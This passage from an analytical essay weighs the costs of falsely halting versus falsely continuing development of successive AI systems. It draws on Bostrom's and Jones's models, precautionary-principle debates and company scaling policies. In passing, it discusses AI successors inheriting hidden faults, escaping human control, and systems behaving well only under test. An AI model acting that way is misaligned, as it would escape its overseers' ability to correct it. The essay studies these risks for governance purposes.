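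Overall, the case that a false halt has real costs is strong, but the size of nearly every item is a guess.

### Why Bostrom and Jones reach opposite verdicts

Bostrom has argued both for accepting almost any delay and against long delays. *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates that each second of delay in settling our local supercluster of galaxies would mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives, even if everyone living there were a biological human.

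Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed, even though this sounds like an argument for speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas people can realistically cause delays of only years or decades. An existential risk threatens human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. He calculated that, for anyone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. By that calculation, a one-year halt is justified if it lowers the risk by more than about one in a billion.

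On this view, delay does almost no harm, but a halt can still be a terrible mistake. If a halt gave the lead to a reckless developer and so raised existential risk by a thousandth of a percentage point, it would be as bad as a 10,000-year delay.

In his 2026 paper, Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. In his simplest model, he assumes they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years if it succeeds, because medicine would keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. A failed launch kills everyone immediately. If x is the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any x below about 97%.

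That figure is extraordinary, but it comes from comparing launching now with never launching. On that comparison, each person loses 1,360 years of life from a false halt and only their remaining 40 years from a false pass. If success raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the cut-off would be 33%.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research reduces the risk. If r is the continuous rate at which risk falls, m₀ the yearly death rate before a successful launch and m₁ the rate afterwards, his formula for the best launch date implies that people should wait until the risk has fallen to

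(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

Setting m₀ to 1/40 and m₁ to 1/1,400 gives the last column below. The delays come from the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

| Yearly fall in risk | Best delay from a 20% risk | Best delay from a 50% risk | Risk at launch after waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | about 19% |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | about 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | about 1% |

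In this version, each month of delay shortens the average person's expected life by about 2.8 years, while a failed launch shortens it by 1,400 years. A month's halt is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about 0.2 percentage points, which is close to the figure in the example above. Someone could accept all of Bostrom's assumptions, including the 97%, and still halt for a month to remove a risk of 0.3%, so the 97% is not an argument against a short halt.

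Another version of Bostrom's model resembles a gate, because the decision to launch depends on test results. The initial risk is unknown and could be anywhere from 1% to 99%, and a new test becomes available each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth. Bostrom finds that the best policy is to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. The tests are weak, since a system with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time and one with a 1% risk passes 99% of the time. He also assumes that a dangerous system cannot recognise a test and behave well for it. Bostrom notes that testing is valuable only if decision-makers act on the results.

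Bostrom's practical advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should move quickly towards powerful AI, then be ready to slow down before fully deploying it. This would put the main halt later than the margin rule does. But his models are a poor guide to earlier gates because they assume that AI causes a catastrophe only at launch, so building the system carries no risk. That assumption is convenient for studying a single launch, but in a chain of successors, N could pass on a fault long before anyone deploys the final system, and people might no longer be able to find it when the late halt begins.

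Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* has attracted strong criticism. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads it as mostly favouring acceleration, a position he calls "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A reader in the online discussion of the paper thought the calculation had almost no relevance for policy but that people would quote it in favour of speed anyway. A reply defended the focus on existing people, but only as one part of a fuller moral view. Bostrom likewise says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

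Jones starts from money instead of lifespan. He estimates that people in the United States value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, with a 1% risk of extinction for each year of use. Using it for another year is worthwhile until people value a year of life at ten times their consumption, because ten is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. If the yearly risk is 2%, that threshold drops to five, below the current six, so people should not use the AI at all.

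If using the AI carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction, how long people should use it depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. At γ = 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, and Jones finds that people should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, with a one in three chance of extinction. At γ = 2, wellbeing has a ceiling however much people consume, and they should stop after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction. Jones describes the yearly risks as "completely made up", so the useful result is how sharply the stopping time changes.

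In his second model, people either adopt AI and face the whole risk at once or never adopt it. At γ = 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9% for 10% growth alone. Infinite consumption would raise this cut-off only to 7.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, the cut-off with 10% growth would rise to 29%, because extra years of life do not lose value in the way that extra consumption does.

The break-even rule converts these cut-offs into a common measure, the ratio of L to C:

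| Estimate | Highest acceptable risk | Implied L/C |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom in 2026, now or never, 1,400 years of life | 97% | about 0.03 |
| Bostrom in 2026, now or never, 60 years of life | 33% | 2 |
| Jones, γ = 2, faster growth and half the death rate | 29% | about 2.4 |
| Jones, γ = 2, faster growth only | 4.9% | about 19 |
| Jones, γ = 3, faster growth only | 1.9% | about 52 |
| Bostrom in 2003, a one-year delay | about one in a billion | about a billion |

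Much of the gap comes from whom each argument counts and what alternative it compares with a dangerous step. The 2003 argument counts everyone who might ever live and compares the step with a delay. The highest cut-offs come from counting existing people's longer lives and comparing the step with giving up the technology for ever. A developer at a gate is usually deciding about a delay, so the now-or-never figures overstate its C unless the halt is likely to become permanent.

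Caring more about the future can favor either more caution or less. When Jones gives later generations more weight, the cut-off for infinite consumption at γ = 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the cut-off from about 30% to 91%, because all those future people would live longer too. This result again assumes that the only alternative is never adopting AI. Jones also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, and acknowledges that many people would disagree.

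The models can be sensitive to mistakes as well as assumptions. Houlden's *The AI Dilemma* (2024) extended Jones's work to decisions about pausing. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code behind the optimal-pause results, and the corrected version recommends a pause in some cases.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones starts from the roughly $10 million at which US policymakers value a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. In most of the scenarios he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI, even when he gives no weight to future generations. For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

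He was writing about spending, but the same price can apply to a halt. A halt that cost the country 1% of a year's GDP would be worthwhile if it lowered everyone's risk of death by only about 0.01 percentage points. This favours short halts, but only if they reduce the risk.

### Two measured cases

Drug regulators regularly make both kinds of mistake, and researchers have data on the diseases involved. In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) asked how strict the US regulator's standard of proof for clinical trials should be to minimize the expected harm from approving drugs that do not work and rejecting drugs that do. They estimated the harm from each mistake using figures from a 2010 study of the burden of disease in the United States.

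The usual standard gives an ineffective drug a 2.5% chance of passing. According to the working-paper version of *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, this was far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no existing therapies in the analysis. The best chance to allow for that disease was 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, 2.5% was too lenient.

These percentages are the chance that a bad drug passes, whereas p is the chance that a system is bad given the evidence. If half of all candidate drugs worked and a trial recognised 90% of those, a 2.5% standard would mean that about 2.7% of approved drugs were ineffective. If fewer candidates worked, that share would be higher.

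The study supports setting the cut-off according to the stakes. A developer might reasonably accept a higher p for a small, reversible change to a training method than for giving its model control of a whole research programme. But the study's numbers do not carry over to AI successors. Regulators can withdraw a bad drug, which mainly harms the patients who take it, and analysts can estimate that harm from many earlier cases. A bad successor might harm people who never agreed to the risk, and there is no record of similar failures from which to estimate L.

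The other case is a real halt, which followed the Fukushima Daiichi accident in 2011. All of Japan's nuclear power stations stopped operating, fossil fuels replaced them, and electricity became more expensive. In *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) treated the price rise as an outside shock and estimated that it reduced electricity use, and that the lower use increased deaths in very cold weather.

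A research brief by Neidell and colleagues gives an estimated 1,232 deaths from the evacuation and 130 projected deaths from radiation. If their results held for the whole country, higher electricity prices would probably cause more deaths than the accident within four years. If the accident's toll is the sum of the two figures, that means about 340 deaths a year from higher prices. Most of the accident's toll would also come from a precaution, the evacuation.

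The 2019 abstract concluded that the shutdown had contributed to more deaths than the accident. The abstract of the journal version, *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi, 2021), also reports that higher prices led to deaths in the cold but omits the comparison with the accident. The finding about higher prices is therefore safer to rely on than the comparison.

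Even if the larger claim is correct, it does not show that the shutdown was a mistake. The deaths the shutdown caused should be compared with those it might have prevented in future accidents, since it could not save anyone from the accident that had already happened. If it caused 340 deaths a year, it would have had to prevent an accident as deadly as Fukushima about once every four years to save as many lives as it took. Accidents that frequent seem unlikely, but the authorities also had to consider worse ones, and the study did not estimate their probability.

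The case does show that a halt can kill people who have no obvious connection to the decision. Nobody would have known from a single death in a cold house that the shutdown had contributed to it, so researchers needed a statistical study to find the effect. Developers could easily overlook similar harms, whether or not they make precaution self-defeating in principle.

A halt at a gate also differs from Japan's shutdown in an important way. Japan withdrew a source of electricity that people already used, while a developer that halts work on N+1 can leave N in service. People would lose the improvements that N+1 might have brought, which could be large, but they would keep what they already depend on. A closer parallel to Japan's shutdown would be switching off AI systems that hospitals already use to treat patients.

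## Whether precaution defeats itself

Japan shut down its nuclear plants as a precaution, and the shutdown probably caused deaths. Some critics think cases like this show that precaution can do harm and that its logic is flawed. A rule that forbids anything that might cause serious harm also forbids precautions that might cause it. If building an AI successor and halting its development might both cause serious harm, a developer following this rule could do neither.

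These critics attack the precautionary principle, an idea from environmental law that people often sum up as "better safe than sorry". According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, regulators in the past often ignored possible harms because nobody had proved what caused them. With asbestos and lung disease, the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

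### Weak and strong forms

Weak forms of the precautionary principle hold that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that a lack of full scientific certainty should not delay cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Cass Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the weak form a truism, though a useful one. In a 1998 poll, nearly a fifth of Americans agreed that nobody should take costly steps against global warming until people were sure it was a problem. Sandin, Peterson and colleagues (2002), in *Five charges against the precautionary principle*, argue that a statement like Rio's only rules out a bad argument and doesn't tell anyone what to do.

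Under strong forms of the precautionary principle, nobody should go ahead with a risky activity until someone has shown that it is safe. The Wingspread Declaration, which a group of scientists, officials and activists issued in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, went further, telling a US Senate subcommittee that decisions should prevent such activities "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur".

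The margin rule is a strong form of precaution. Sunstein describes four versions of precaution, taken from the legal scholar Richard Stewart, and the margin rule is closest to the one Stewart calls prohibitory. That version bans an activity that might do substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it presents "no appreciable risk". Stewart's "margin of safety" version resembles the margin rule mainly in name. It keeps an activity some way below a level that already appears harmless, and nobody knows of such a level for AI successors.

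Sunstein remarks that once the burden of proof has moved, everything depends on what people have to show. Blackwelder's wording would require a developer to prove that no harm will follow, which is impossible. The margin rule requires a "sufficient" margin, and how well the rule can be defended against its critics depends largely on what that word means.

### Sunstein's argument

Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* (2005) contains the best-known attack on the strong principle. The argument has five steps:

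1. The strong principle requires precautions against any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the precautions are expensive.
2. Leaving an activity alone allows such risks to continue.
3. Precautions create such risks too. They can deprive people of something that would have saved lives, or push them towards a substitute with dangers of its own.
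4. The principle therefore forbids acting, not acting, and everything in between.
5. People overlook this because some risks are much easier to notice than others.

One of Sunstein's examples is arsenic in drinking water. The Clinton administration wanted to lower the American limit from 50 parts per billion to 10, which would have cost over $200 million and saved between five and 112 lives a year. But the head of the Environmental Protection Agency worried that the expense would close some water companies and leave people to dig wells, in regions where natural arsenic can exceed 700 parts per billion. A precaution against arsenic could then lead some people to drink more of it. Sunstein's *A Concluding Note* (2005), which ends the book, gives the example of preemptive war, where a government attacks to remove a threat and may increase the danger instead.

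Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle because "it leads in no direction at all", not because it leads to too much caution.

Step 4 only follows if the principle applies to precautions as well as to the activities they restrict. The margin rule, as stated, sets a test for building N+1 but none for halting, so it can never forbid both, and a developer who follows it always knows what to do. Sunstein's charge of paralysis therefore does not apply to the rule as written. But the rule exists because nobody should run an unproven risk of catastrophe, and that reason applies to a halt as much as to a successor. A defender who tests only the successor avoids the contradiction by ignoring the risks of halting. This objection to the margin rule is stronger than the charge of paralysis, and it needs an answer.

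Sunstein supports step 5 with psychology. *Behind the Precautionary Principle* (2005), a chapter of the book, says that the principle gives guidance only to people who wear "blinders", and lists five reasons why they might. People judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind. They focus on the worst case and neglect how unlikely it is. They dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain, so a new hazard troubles them more than going without a new cure. They trust nature more than technology, and they forget that interfering with one part of a system affects the rest.

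All of this could lead a developer to undercount the harm from a halt. But the same psychology can also lead a developer to underrate the risk of continuing development, because nobody has ever lost control of a chain of successors and people easily underrate a risk when no examples come to mind. Sunstein's five reasons explain why people miss one side of a decision, but not which side a developer is missing.

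### Far-fetched catastrophes

The philosopher Neil Manson observed that versions of the precautionary principle share three parts: a possible harm, some level of evidence for it, and a remedy. He singled out what he called the catastrophe principle, in which the harm is catastrophic and its mere possibility counts as enough evidence.

This version has the same weakness as Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. A standard reply is that a different god might exist who punishes exactly that belief. Similarly, if bare possibilities count, they count against every option, including precautions, because it is always possible to imagine a catastrophe that a precaution might cause. For example, halting work on N+1 might deprive the world of the one system that would have spotted an approaching comet.

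Sandin and colleagues illustrate a similar worry with an invented food colouring, R&D Orange No. 17, that has one chance in 10¹⁹ of giving someone cancer over a 70-year life. A precautionary principle that took every possibility seriously would ban it. They think this reading misrepresents the principle, and they found no authoritative version that requires precautions without any particular evidence of a hazard. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster likewise writes that everyone working on the subject seems to agree that the threat must be a realistic possibility.

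The danger behind the margin rule probably meets that standard. In the experiments described earlier, faults passed between small models through harmless-looking data, and in one case grew with repeated training. This is much better evidence than anyone has for the comet, though it is far from proof that a powerful successor would go wrong.

Manson's objection can still apply to the rule itself. Read literally, the rule might require a halt whenever the developer cannot exclude the possibility that N is below the threshold, and no test could exclude it completely. To avoid this problem, the rule has to define "sufficient" with a number, for example by accepting a 2% chance that N is below the threshold.

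### Peterson's impossibility theorems

Martin Peterson made a more formal attack in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2006), four years after he helped write the defence by Sandin and colleagues. He listed conditions that any reasonable decision rule should meet and proved two theorems showing that no version of the principle can meet them all. He concluded that nobody can reasonably apply the principle to decisions that may have fatal outcomes.

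Two simple conditions are enough to show a clash of this kind, though Peterson's own proofs are more general:

- Precaution: if one option is more likely than another to end in catastrophe, choose the other.
- Trade-off: for any substantial benefit, there is some increase in the chance of catastrophe so small that the benefit is worth it.

Suppose option A has a chance q of catastrophe, and option B has a slightly higher chance, q + ε, but cures malaria. The precaution condition favours A for every ε above zero. The trade-off condition favours B once ε is small enough, perhaps one in a trillion, so no rule can satisfy both conditions.

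Most people would give up the precaution condition, since they routinely accept tiny risks of disaster for ordinary benefits. In *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) proves similar results for two plausible versions of the principle. He says they show how hard it is to combine the principle with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods, but that people's conclusions will depend on their other commitments. Someone who rejects all such trade-offs could keep the precaution condition and accept the consequences.

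Boyer-Kassem disputed Peterson's argument in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (2017). Peterson replied in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (2017) that Boyer-Kassem had not questioned the logic of the theorem. Boyer-Kassem maintained his objections in a rejoinder, *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent* (2017). If the logic is sound, the disagreement must be about whether Peterson's conditions are the right ones, which a proof cannot settle.

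The break-even rule from the previous section does not have this problem. A larger benefit from the successor raises C, the loss from a false halt, and so raises the cut-off for p, the chance that the system is below the threshold. Peterson's critics and supporters would both expect a reasonable rule to permit this kind of trade-off.

A fixed cut-off is cruder. If it is 2%, a developer may proceed at 1.9% for a trivial benefit but must halt at 2.1% even if the successor would cure malaria. Speed limits have the same flaw, and people keep them because a limit that each driver could adjust to the importance of the journey would not restrain anyone. A developer that could raise its cut-off whenever the next system looked valuable would be similarly unrestrained. Some inconsistency near the cut-off may be acceptable if it prevents developers from making exceptions for themselves.

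### When to choose by the worst case

Several of the principle's defenders, and Sunstein himself, think precaution makes sense within limits. They mainly discuss a rule called maximin, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, regardless of how likely any outcome is.

The maximin rule, which chooses the option with the least bad worst outcome, would be absurd as a general policy, since it would forbid crossing a road where the worst outcome is death. In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed using it only under conditions he adapted from John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities and must care relatively little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees. The alternatives must have possible outcomes they cannot accept, and every outcome they consider must be realistic.

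A developer at a gate clearly meets Gardiner's condition about probabilities, because any figure for the alignment threshold is a guess. Whether the developer meets the condition about gains depends on how long the halt lasts. A halt of a few months only postpones most of the benefits of N+1, but a permanent halt gives them up, which would matter a great deal to anyone who accepts Bostrom's estimate of 1,400 years of life. The cautious option must also guarantee a tolerable outcome, which a halt does only if it does not risk a catastrophe of its own. Gardiner's conditions therefore support the margin rule for short halts in fairly calm circumstances much more than they support an indefinite ban.

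Not everyone accepts that these conditions capture what precaution is. *There is no core to precaution* argues that no single rule or formula can, and that a handful of practices from navigation match people's intuitions better. This is a useful warning against expecting too much from one cut-off. But a developer at a gate still has to decide whether to proceed, and good practices may not be enough to settle that decision.

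Sunstein makes an exception similar to Gardiner's. In *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear* (2005), he proposes an Anti-Catastrophe Principle for catastrophic risks to which nobody can assign probabilities. Facing such risks, he writes, regulators "might well do best to follow maximin". He also leaves room for precautions against irreversible harm and for margins of safety against some lesser risks. The best-known critic of the precautionary principle thus accepts a version of it in roughly the circumstances the margin rule was designed for.

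Sunstein has since applied this thinking to AI. *‘We simply do not know’* is about Knightian uncertainty, in which people can say what might happen but not how likely it is. Sunstein names AI as a possible example. He finds maximin tempting in such cases but sees serious problems with it when removing the worst case would sacrifice very large benefits or create uncertain dangers of its own. By contrast, an article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, calls AI a prime example of a technology that suits a precautionary maximin strategy. It argues that regulation is worthwhile if it reduces a meaningful catastrophic risk. That argument is persuasive only if regulation does not add a comparable risk somewhere else.

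*Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart, 2025) includes minimax regret among the other cautious rules that do without probabilities. Under this rule, people choose the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. For a developer, the greatest regret from proceeding is L, the loss from a false pass, and the greatest regret from halting is C, so the developer halts whenever L is larger than C. If L were only twice C, minimax regret would require a halt even at a 1% chance of a false pass, whereas the break-even rule would allow the developer to proceed at any chance up to 33%. Because ignoring probabilities can require a halt at such low risk, a developer should do it only when it has no usable estimate.

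### Steel's two requirements

A review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes how the philosopher Daniel Steel answers the charge of self-defeat. Like Manson, Steel builds each version of the principle from a harm, a level of evidence and a precaution. He then requires the precaution to be proportional, which involves two tests:

- Consistency: the version that recommends a precaution must not also recommend against it.
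- Efficiency: if several precautions pass the consistency test, the version must prefer the less costly ones.

The consistency test gives a developer a way to check Sunstein's objection. In the margin rule, the harm is a chain of successors escaping human control, the evidence is the developer's failure to show that the chance of this is below, say, 2%, and the precaution is a halt. The test requires the developer to apply the same rule to the halt, asking whether halting could cause an equally grave catastrophe and whether it can show that the chance is below 2%.

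Some versions of the margin rule will fail this test in some circumstances. Steel's approach treats each version separately, so the failure of one is no reason to reject the others.

Steel's efficiency test would change the margin rule more. If evidence is missing, the rule as stated allows only a halt to work on the successor. Under the test, a measure with fewer drawbacks would be preferable if it were sufficient. For example, people might write the most sensitive training code themselves, or the developer might divide the step to N+1 into several smaller ones and check each. If either would bring the risk below the cut-off, a full halt would be wasteful. Sunstein similarly suggests that, under weak forms of the principle, weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, and stronger evidence might justify disclosure or controls.

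Developers will be inclined to believe that remedies short of a halt are enough. A developer that wants to replace a halt with closer supervision should therefore have to show that the supervision is sufficient.

### The five charges

Sandin and colleagues defend the precautionary principle against five complaints. Each of them also applies to the margin rule.

Sandin and colleagues admit that the precautionary principle is vague, as critics say, and that older rules are clearer because courts and officials have spent years interpreting them. They propose specifying which hazards the rule covers, how much evidence triggers it, what action follows, and whether that action is compulsory. The margin rule specifies all of these except how much evidence is needed. The working group's failure to agree on conditions for recursive self-improvement shows that this gap is serious.

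They answer the charge of absolutism, the one about the food colouring, by requiring a certain level of evidence or by ignoring any risk below a stated probability. The second option, they point out, requires knowing only whether the probability of harm is below the threshold, not its exact value. Likewise, a developer does not have to know whether p is 0.3% or 1.1% to pass a 2% gate. Present methods cannot show even that p is below 2%, but doing so would be easier than measuring p.

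Critics also say that precaution increases risk, because avoiding one danger may create another. Banning a pesticide, for example, could cause crops to fail and people to starve. Sandin and colleagues reply that the fault lies in too narrow an analysis, and that any decision rule leads to bad decisions if major consequences are left out. They recommend applying the precautionary principle to the precautions themselves.

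This reply is weaker than they suggest. Someone who maximises expected benefit but overlooks famine will get a better answer by adding it to the calculation. Under an absolute precautionary principle, however, once famine is counted, both the pesticide and the ban are forbidden. Looking at the whole problem helps only if the rule can compare risks, so this reply works only with the cut-off used to answer the charge of absolutism.

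Sandin and colleagues accept that the principle is a value judgement, since the alternative is one too. Requiring full scientific proof before taking a precaution means deciding that an unnecessary precaution is at least as bad as a missed danger. They quote the philosopher Richard Rudner, who wrote in 1953 that how sure people need to be depends on "how serious a mistake would be". The break-even rule expresses the same idea in numbers. A developer that proceeds until someone proves danger has also chosen a ratio of L to C, usually without stating it.

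The last complaint is that the principle is unscientific. Sandin and colleagues distinguish going beyond science from contradicting it. Two developers could run the same tests on N and agree about what every result means, yet one halts because the results don't demonstrate a margin while the other proceeds because they don't demonstrate a danger. They disagree about how much evidence an action needs, which is not a scientific question.

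### A case where the rule fails

Suppose criminals are using a widely available AI system to find flaws in the software that runs hospitals and power grids. N is helping to repair them but is falling behind, and N+1 could probably keep up. The developer's cut-off is a 2% chance of catastrophe.

| | Lowest plausible chance of catastrophe | Highest plausible chance |
|---|---|---|
| Build N+1 now | 1% | 12% |
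| Halt | close to 0% | 20% |

Sunstein's objection succeeds here. The margin rule requires a halt because the developer cannot show that building N+1 is below the cut-off. But the developer cannot show that halting is below the cut-off either, so both options are unacceptable by the rule's own standard. The rule favours a halt only because it is never applied to halting.

Maximin does not help, because the worst outcome of each option is a catastrophe. On the highest figures, building N+1 is the better option, but all the figures are guesses, and halting would be better on a slightly different guess. The developer's best hope is to find another option, such as training a narrow system that repairs software and has no part in building later successors, or lending its engineers to the hospitals. If no such option exists, the developer has to act on its best estimate of the two risks, without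 further guidance from the margin rule.

A developer could abuse this exception by claiming that every halt risks disaster. The claim that halting is dangerous should meet the same standard as the claim that N+1 is dangerous. In this example, the evidence is that there are real attacks and N is visibly losing ground. Without evidence of that kind, the claim is closer to the comet example.

### A case where it survives

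Now suppose there is no emergency. As in the earlier toy example, the developer estimates a 9% chance that N is below the threshold. For simplicity, assume every false pass ends in catastrophe. N stays in service during a halt.

Other dangers remain during a halt, and N+1 might have reduced them. On the earlier figure, the chance that one of them ends civilisation is 0.1% a year. Even if N+1 would have removed them all on its first day, an assumption that favours the critic, a year's halt adds at most 0.1 percentage points of risk, compared with 9% from proceeding. With a cut-off of 2%, the rule permits the halt but not N+1, so it does not defeat itself.

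A halt that adds 0.1% risk each year would stay within a 2% cut-off for about 20 years, but within a stricter cut-off of 0.1% for only one. The less risk a developer is willing to accept, the sooner a halt exceeds the limit, which is a strong reason to give every halt a review date. Reaching that date doesn't mean the developer should resume. If the risk of resuming (p) is still 9%, halting for another year at 0.1% is the smaller risk. But from then on the developer has to justify halting by comparing the two risks, because halting no longer meets its own standard of safety.

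In this case the two risks differ mainly in size. A difference in reversibility can also be enough to favor halting. If both risks were about 5% but the developer could end the halt within days of the first sign of trouble, it could avoid much of the danger from halting, but could not similarly avoid the danger from a runaway successor. Ending the halt would not undo all of its effects, however, such as the deaths of people who had been waiting for a treatment.

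The developer might have experiments that suggest N passes on faults, but only a vague story about how halting could end in disaster. That is a good reason to take the first risk more seriously, provided people have looked equally hard for evidence of both. AI safety researchers study how models go wrong, and far fewer people study what a halt would do, so some of the imbalance in the evidence may only reflect this difference in attention.

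### What remains of the objection

To withstand these criticisms, the margin rule must state the highest chance of a false pass that the developer will accept. It must also require the developer to estimate the danger of halting, say at the start what evidence would end the halt, and set a date for reviewing it. These additions make the rule coherent, because a developer can then check whether a halt meets the standard that the successor failed. The practical part of Sunstein's objection remains, since somebody has to do that check every time and the result will sometimes favour proceeding.

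Peterson could say that the amended rule survives only by giving up what made it precautionary, since once it weighs L against C, it is ordinary cost-benefit analysis with a large number on one side. Much of this is true. When a developer has a reliable estimate of p, the amended rule and a careful cost-benefit analysis should give the same answer. They differ when the estimate is poor. A cost-benefit analyst can enter a best guess of 1% and proceed, but under the amended rule the developer must halt unless it can show that the figure is below the cut-off.

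Sunstein would probably accept that default for a catastrophe with no known probability, but not as a standing policy for AI development. He wants regulators to consider the risks on all sides, and the amended rule still requires examining the successor first and the halt second. A developer could address this concern by having a separate team argue against halting before each gate.

The American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects on different grounds (AEI 2024). It argues that risk frameworks derived from the precautionary principle suit older AI systems better than large language models, and it prefers rules for specific applications. Such rules may be sensible for a chatbot that gives medical advice, but they are less useful to a developer deciding whether N should build N+1, because the harm could arise before N+1 has any application to regulate.

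Some supporters of strong precaution would reject the amended rule too. Sandin and colleagues note that certain environmentalists value the principle as an alternative to decisions based on calculated risk, and may be hostile to any cut-off. On their view, a company should not be free to accept a 2% chance of losing control of AI, whatever it expects to gain. Comparing L and C cannot resolve this objection, because they object partly to who makes the choice. Most of the people who would bear the risk from N+1 have never heard of the gate, so they have not agreed to that risk as a patient agrees to a 2% risk in surgery.

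## If-then commitments in company safety frameworks

Since September 2023, when Anthropic issued its Responsible Scaling Policy, AI companies have published rules about when they would stop development. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar safety frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by Williams and Freund. Most of these frameworks depend on if-then commitments, which require less of a developer than the margin rule does.

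### Karnofsky's form of the commitment

Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. In his version, a developer specifies in advance a dangerous capability and the safeguards it would require. If a model has the capability and the safeguards are missing, the developer delays deployment, and if necessary development, until they are ready.

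His main example is a model that could guide a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The developer could release such a model only if determined users reliably failed to get this help from it, and could store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that could not store it that securely should not keep it at all, so in practice it would pause development when tests showed that its models were close to this capability.

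Karnofsky presents if-then commitments as a way to prepare for danger without slowing AI needlessly. Someone who expects a dangerous capability next year can accept the commitment, and so can someone who expects it never to arrive and so anticipates having to do little more than run the tests. Models without the capability are unaffected. The developer also knows early which safeguards it will need, and may finish them before any delay becomes necessary.

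The margin rule differs from an if-then commitment in what ends a halt. Under an if-then commitment, the developer resumes once the listed safeguards are in place, and engineers know how to build many of them. The margin rule concerns model N's own alignment, so N could fail it however well its data centre is guarded. The margin rule also applies before every successor, whereas an if-then commitment takes effect once for each capability.

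If-then commitments suit dangers with known remedies. Weapons advice roughly fits, although it is still difficult to prevent users from bypassing a model's refusals. AI research fits less well, because part of the danger is that the AI doing the research is misaligned, and nobody has a list of safeguards that would rule this out. When companies wrote the "then" half of their commitments on AI research, they therefore had to require an argument for safety instead of specific safeguards.

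### The clauses on automated AI research

Companies revise these clauses often. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so each column below has a date. The first two columns compare Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| | Anthropic, May 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 | OpenAI, April 2025 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
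|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Models could replace all Anthropic's researchers, or AI doubles the pace of progress | AI research becomes fully automated | A model can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |
| Evidence | An "affirmative case" about misaligned goals | Risk reports and alignment assessments, with outside review | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A safety case |
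| Standard | Risks at "acceptable levels" | None that binds the company alone; a "strong argument" recommended to the industry | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | Risk at an acceptable level |
| Action if the evidence falls short | No training or deployment, under a general pledge | Publish the assessment; pausing is optional | Halt development | Withhold deployment, including large-scale internal use |
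| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, with approval from the board and a trust in some cases | Chief executive or a delegate, advised by a safety group; a board committee can overrule | Internal review councils |
| Exceptions | A competitor crosses the threshold without equivalent safeguards | Stronger measures depend on competitors | A competitor does so, but OpenAI must announce the change and remain more protective | Some measures depend on the rest of the industry |

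OpenAI's clause makes the firmest commitment to halt. According to Karnofsky's primer, in 2024 OpenAI allowed further development only of models whose risk after safeguards was "high" or below, on a scale that ended at "critical". The 2025 version defined the critical level for AI research as either an AI research scientist better than any human, or a full generation of improvement in about four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace kept up for several months. At either point OpenAI would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards.

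That second definition would trigger a halt very late. If each generation took four weeks, a developer that waited three months to be sure would have built about three successors before halting. A lower level, at which models help every researcher as much as a capable engineer would, requires only better security.

In the 2024 safety framework, as quoted in the Carnegie Endowment primer, Google DeepMind committed to put work on hold if a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, "or implement additional protocols" such as more precise warning tests. Better tests may be a sensible response, but building them does not halt development. The 2025 version also required a safety case before large-scale internal use. This improvement matters for successors because N could do most of its work on N+1 before any customer had used either.

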